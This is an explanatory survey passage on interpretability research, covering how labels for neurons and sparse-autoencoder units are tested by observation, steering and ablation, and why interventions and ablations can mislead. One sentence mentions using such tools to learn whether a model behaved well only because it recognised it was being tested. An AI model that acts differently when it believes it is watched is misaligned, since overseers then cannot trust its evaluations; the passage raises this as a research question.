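This matters for steering. When Arad and colleagues discarded units with low output scores, their results improved two- to threefold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing the units whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour.

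### Testing the same labels by observation and by intervention

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses two modes to test the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The *observational mode* tests whether a neuron activates on the strings that its label picks out. The *intervention mode* tests whether the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept in the label, meaning that information about the concept reaches the output through the neuron. For example, if a neuron mediates "years", overwriting its activation on one year with its activation on another should change the model's later output about the year.

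The labels did badly even in the observational mode. Huang and colleagues looked at the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored as well explained. The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the strings that fitted a label did not activate the neuron, and the labels missed half of the strings that activated it. In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons mediated the concepts.

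The second result undermines any inference from a good observational score to a causal role, since these were the labels with the best scores. It doesn't prove that the neurons do nothing. Some labels may have named the wrong concept, so a neuron could fail the test while mediating a different one. A concept might also be spread over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect.

### Describing a unit by its effects

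If examples of what activates a unit don't reveal what it does, a label could be based on its effects instead. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of description. The usual kind is based on the text that activates the unit most. The second is based on the words that the unit's output direction favours, which they read from the weights, and the third on the words whose scores change most when they turn the unit up.

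The experimenters tested each description against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. The output test was a matching test on steered text. The model containing the unit continued prompts such as "I think" while the experimenters amplified the unit, and they then repeated this with two random units. The judge, GPT-4o mini, saw the description and the three sets of text and picked the set that matched, so nominal chance was 33.3%.

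Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input side. On the output side, a judge using them picked the right steered text 49.2% of the time for one group of Gemma 2 units, compared with 56.5% for descriptions from the weights and 54.9% for descriptions from amplification. For one group of GPT-2 units they scored 34.0%, no better than guessing, though the best single kind of description scored only 38.3%. The three kinds were about equal in some other groups. Descriptions that combined the evidence generally did best on both sides.

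Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 units, comparing those based on activating text with those based on the weights.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In one example, a unit fires on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. The two are related through phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a person who had seen only the activating text would not have mentioned war. The descriptions probably agree less often than the table suggests, because the comparison used descriptions that had passed both tests.

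People seem to find it hard to identify a unit's effect on output. Graduate students did worse than the machine judge in the three-way test on steered text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this is because the effects are often subtle and spread over many short texts. A person's failure on such a test would therefore be weak evidence against a description.

Output-based descriptions can also help with units that a matching test can't include. Some SAE units are "dead", meaning they don't fire on anything in the collection, so they have no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on what such units promote, and the prompts activated 62% of the dead units in one type of SAE and 9% in another.

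The two sides can come apart because a neuron in a language model has separate weights for reading and writing, and nothing requires them to involve the same concept. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split each set of weights into components, each tied to a group of related words. They could then remove a single component $v$ (scaled to length 1) from a weight vector $w$:

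$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

After a component was removed from the reading weights, the neuron nearly stopped firing on inputs that matched that component and fired almost as before on the others. Removing a component from the writing weights made that component's words 87% to 90% rarer in text decoded from those weights, while removing a different component made them slightly more common. The decoding used a special prompt to read out the weights, so this second result is about what the neuron can contribute, not how often it changes the model's ordinary answers.

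Avrahamy and colleagues also ran a matching test for the reading side, with a machine judge. The judge received a text that activates the neuron and picked one of five component descriptions. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, where chance is 20%. They could not run the same test for the writing side because all the writing components contribute whenever the neuron fires, so no single one is the right match for a given text.

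### Adding an intervention to the explanation

A matching test can also keep its ordinary queries and include an intervention in the explanation. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this for SAE units in two image networks. They multiplied a unit's activation by a factor $\gamma$, which shifts the network's internal description $h$ of an image patch along the unit's direction $w$:

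$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,a\,w$$

A separate decoder then turned the shifted description back into a picture. For one unit, the top photographs showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the unit might have responded instead to the pose of the tail or to birds in flight. In the reconstructions, turning the unit up made the tail whiter without changing its pose.

The judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. The photographs in each pair had similar overall representations in the network but activated the unit to very different degrees. The test covered 1,000 units, with five pairs each, and eight combinations of network and photo collection. The table gives the share of correct answers.

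| Explanation | Birds (NABirds, DINOv3) | ImageNet (DINOv3) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Strong examples | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Strong examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Strong and weak examples | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Strong and weak examples and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

When the judge already had strong and weak examples, the reconstructions helped in seven of the eight combinations, but they added only about one point on average, compared with about five for weak examples. Some of those five points may come from elimination, as in the control experiment on ResNet-50, so weak examples don't necessarily improve the judge's understanding more than reconstructions do.

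The reconstructions also represent the unit imperfectly. Gu and colleagues checked whether steering moved the target unit's activation in the intended direction. It did so only 64.4% of the time for units that describe single patches, and 87.0% of the time for units that summarise the whole image, which the researchers steered through a combination of patch units. A picture labelled "unit turned up" may therefore sometimes show something other than what higher activation of that unit represents in the network.

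In their August 2026 study of prompt edits, described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues used interventions in the questions instead of the explanations. Tools that read activations did not help predictors judge whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. The predictors could read the model's activations but not alter them, because a predictor that could intervene might have measured the answer instead of predicting it.

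The tools sometimes gave useful hints. For the misread random-number function, one tool reported that the model was probably generating an integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the parameter names as the cause. But cases in which the output missed the cause or misled the predictor offset these successes. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, concludes that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. It also notes that every behaviour in the test could be explained by editing the prompt. The tools may be more useful where such an edit is hard to make, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

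The judges in both studies were language models, so neither result establishes what people would do with the same evidence.

### When the intervention misleads

Changing the input can introduce something new. A painted square adds edges, which might activate a channel that responds to sharp edges. A change to a prompt can alter several things at once, so Karvonen and colleagues used machine judges to filter out such edits.

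Interventions on a unit can put the network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common methods do this. The change can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the expected behaviour in a way the network otherwise wouldn't. The mesh channel's activation reaches about 6 on real photographs. If an experimenter sets it to 60, the next layer may pass thresholds that no photograph reaches, like those Geirhos and colleagues built into their altered networks. The network might then output "fence" even if the channel plays no part in how it recognises real fences.

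A success can therefore be as hard to interpret as a failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Successful steering is good evidence that a unit can affect the output, but weaker evidence that it does so in normal use.

The result also depends on how strongly a unit is pushed. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested SAE units that were more active on a task than on neutral text. Within the range of strengths tested, 2.7% of them did not respond in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, and 46% did not respond in a later layer. Some might have responded to a stronger push, but strong pushes can reduce the text to repetition, as they did with "school" and "hair".

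Ablation has the opposite problem, because the rest of the network can mask the loss by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words) led another layer to have a larger effect, which partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) argues that such compensation makes ablation unreliable for measuring how much a component contributes. The compensation matters less for finding the most important components, because it is usually incomplete and a few components are far more important than the rest.

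Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation often exists before anyone removes anything. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry just over half of the effect. Other parts of the model constantly counteract these neurons. When an experimenter weakens the main signal, this counteracting effect weakens too, which looks like a repair.

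Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation on one scale, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the main neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation it would have for the opposite statement. The contribution of another part of the model, $r$, is then close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

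A part with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*. Suppose the main neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ subtracts 2. Removing the neuron's signal removes both the 5 and the −2, so the score falls by only 3 and the ablation understates the neuron's direct contribution.

The line described 68 of the 81 directions they tested, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had selected directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

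Setting a unit to zero can reverse and exaggerate its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Setting it to 4 would remove the information. Setting it to 0 puts it at $\lambda = -2$ on the same scale, which is further from "true" than the false statement would put it.

An ablation that has no effect is therefore ambiguous. If the mesh channel has no connections to the next layer, switching it off changes nothing because the network doesn't use it. If the network has a second mesh channel that can do the same job, switching off the first may also change nothing. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by checking the connections or by switching off both channels at once.
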